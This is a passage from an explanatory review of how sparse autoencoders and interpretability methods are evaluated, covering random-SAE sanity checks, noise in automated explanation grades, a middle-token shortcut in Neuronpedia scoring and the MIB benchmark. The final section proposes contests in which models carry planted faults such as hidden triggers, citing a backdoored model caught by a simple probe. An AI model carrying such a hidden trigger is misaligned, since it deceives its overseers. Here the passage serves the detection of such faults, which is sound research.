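A simpler check is to score SAEs that have hardly been able to learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted SAE training in three ways. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights did, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the mildest version, the directions started out random and could move, but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, where 1 means no movement.

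| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These headline figures make the problem look slightly worse than it is. The reconstruction figure comes from the mildest version, and a similarity of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a completely different direction. That is a strong match in Gemma 2 2B, the model Korznikov and colleagues used, because its activations have 2,304 numbers and two random directions in so large a space are almost unrelated. When they froze the directions or the encoder completely, reconstruction and RAVEL scores dropped to around 0.6, so those measures can distinguish learning from chance.

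Sparse probing was much worse at telling trained SAEs from random ones. In one comparison, where guessing would score 0.50, an SAE with entirely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, and an SAE with a random encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because the dictionary is so large. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by luck. Chanin's version of the check was more reassuring, with an SAE with random weights scoring 0.745 on sae-probes, well below the trained one's 0.881. Still, someone who saw only the 0.745 might have taken it for a mediocre trained SAE.

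Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data, with 3,200 true features represented in activations of 100 numbers. Three of the designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, the Top-k SAE, found 43%. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

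### Scores for automatic explanations

People can't check all of Neuronpedia's machine-written explanations of features, so researchers have a second language model grade them. This model reads an explanation and predicts where the feature is active.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked how much the grade depends on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. They used four grading methods on SAEs for two language models, with about 250 features per experiment. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanation and the wording of the explanation. They also compared SAEs of different designs. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did, for every method and both models. In one case the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for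 less than 7%.

Rewording an explanation made little difference to most methods. Drawing new examples made a large difference. For three of the four methods, the ten best-explained features from one draw overlapped with those from the next about as much as chance would predict. Changing the collection of texts also mattered, although some of that effect is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia.

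These results are a bigger problem for choosing individual features than for comparing whole SAEs. Random variation from sampling largely cancels out over many features, which is why Chanin's repeated scores, each an average over 1,000 features, hardly changed. But averages from different papers may still not be comparable, since one method's average ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the texts.

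Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different flaw in one of the methods behind the grades stored on Neuronpedia. In this method, the grader sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The feature is active in only some of the excerpts. Chen examined 500 random features of GPT-2 Small and found that in 91% of the excerpts where the feature was active, its activation was strongest on the middle token, because Neuronpedia had cut the excerpts around that point. A grader could therefore ignore the explanation and answer "yes" whenever the middle token was marked. Chen calculated that this rule scores 0.979, where guessing scores 0.5. The language models that did the grading scored 0.838, and a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969.

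Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on the inactive excerpts were really in random places, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models could be luck. The counting rule does not depend on where those marks are. The language models also showed no sign of using the shortcut. In the few cases where the shortcut was wrong, they rarely gave the same answer.

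However, a grader trained on such data would probably learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small grader on the stored excerpts, and it lost 63% of its score on excerpts cut at random points. An identical grader given no explanations reached 83% of the first one's score on the original kind of excerpt. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random and reporting, next to every grade, the best score a rule can get without using the explanation. SAEBench's version of the test shows excerpts without marks, so neither of these rules would work on it.

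### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench can compare SAEs only with one another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed the two-part Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare quite different methods and to judge them by what happens when someone alters the model.

In one part, a method has to find the connections inside the model that matter for a task. The tester leaves those connections alone and replaces the rest with values from a different prompt. If *m* is the margin by which the model prefers one answer to another, the score is

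faithfulness = (m with only the chosen connections intact − m with everything replaced) / (m for the full model − m with everything replaced)

If the three margins are 4, 1 and 5, faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. The tester repeats this for sets containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so that a high score can't come from picking one convenient size.

The other part starts from a guess about the steps a model takes. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store the fact that it has to carry a one. The tester uses an interpretability method to find the features that may hold that fact, then replaces their values with the ones they have when the model adds 30 and 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method found the right features, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

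The best method overall for finding connections estimates their importance from the model's gradients, which takes much less compute than testing them one by one. Distributed alignment search, which trains new directions to fit the guess, worked best for finding stored facts. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. In the test of where Gemma 2 2B stores a city's continent, the model behaved as predicted in 75% of cases with the trained directions, 66% with neurons and 64% with SAE features. The trained directions had an advantage because they were trained to fit the guess. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since Mueller and colleagues selected both in the same way.

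No method found convincing evidence that the models represent the carried one when they add. The models may add in some other way, or may store the carried one in a form these methods can't detect. The benchmark doesn't show which explanation is right, because here too nobody knows how the models actually add.

The one exception is a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to perform one of the tasks with connections they had chosen in advance. On that model, the overall winner scored 0.71, and several variants that were simpler or needed less computation scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Testing connections one by one came narrowly first on the same task in GPT-2 Small but scored 0.28 on the model with known connections, below the 0.44 for a random choice. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for that method because it is slow, which may partly explain the low score. One small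 model is not much evidence, but it suggests that the ranking could be different if more of the answers were known.

The benchmark covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks such as simple sums and school science questions. The part about stored facts uses only examples that the model gets right, although safety researchers often want to know why a model goes wrong. Both parts also require someone to name the task or fact in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can find things nobody thought to look for, a use for which Google DeepMind's team still values SAEs.

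### One yardstick for many groups

Improvements to SAEs mostly come in small steps. A group changes one detail and publishes the version that scores better, and others build on it. If a shared benchmark's scores are mostly noise, the whole field may adopt a change that does nothing and drop one that would have helped, whereas a bad private test misleads mainly the group that uses it. As far as Chanin knows, Google DeepMind chose the nested portions for some SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 the same way he did in his experiment, so a choice that SAEBench can barely assess may already be built into dictionaries that many people use.

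Errors can also pass from one benchmark to another. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) wanted a cheaper measure of interpretability that needs no language model as a judge. They treated SAEBench's scores as the truth and tuned their formula to match them as closely as possible, which raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. The two benchmarks will therefore probably agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

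However, researchers found all of these flaws because the benchmarks were public. Van der Ben and colleagues used SAEs that the SAEBench team had released, Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench's tests, and Chen could recalculate grades because Neuronpedia had stored each answer. Chanin's repeated runs, which covered four SAEs, took about 40 hours on one high-end graphics card and about $30 in fees, which many university groups could afford. Outsiders can't do the same for a test that a company keeps private.

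AI agents may make such checks routine. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, had agents rerun the code behind 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by other agents. The checking agents found 67 of the 87 problems human reviewers had identified, plus 51 the reviewers had missed. When the checking agents could not run the code, their agreement with the reviewers dropped from over 80% to about 45%.

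An audit helps only if researchers act on it, and they may be slow to do so. SAEBench first appeared in December 2024, so researchers had more than a year to rely on SCR and TPP before Chanin's paper. With ImageNet, few researchers switched to the corrected version.

### Tests with planted answers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark borrows part of CASP's idea of withholding the answers. It keeps a private set of test prompts, some with names and objects that competitors have never seen. This stops people from tuning a method to those prompts, but the organisers, like the competitors, don't know the true mechanism.

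The organisers would have to create a real answer before they could withhold it. They could train a model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden trigger, and challenge competitors to find it by studying the model's internals. Hubinger and colleagues' model with the 2024 trigger shows that such a fault can be planted, but a very simple probe detected that trigger. The organisers would therefore need to plant faults in several ways and check that some are hard to detect.

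They would also need to include models with no planted fault, because otherwise a method that reports a fault in every model would look perfect. Some teams should work only from the model's outputs, because if they do just as well, studying the internals has added nothing. Each round would also need new models, since competitors would quickly learn what the old ones contained.

Even then, the organisers would know what the model had learned to do, but not necessarily how. To test whether a method finds the right mechanism, they would have to specify the mechanism themselves, as Mueller and colleagues did in their small model. That gets harder as models grow. CASP also gets its answers from laboratories that were going to determine the structures anyway, while the organisers of a contest like this would have to pay for every answer.
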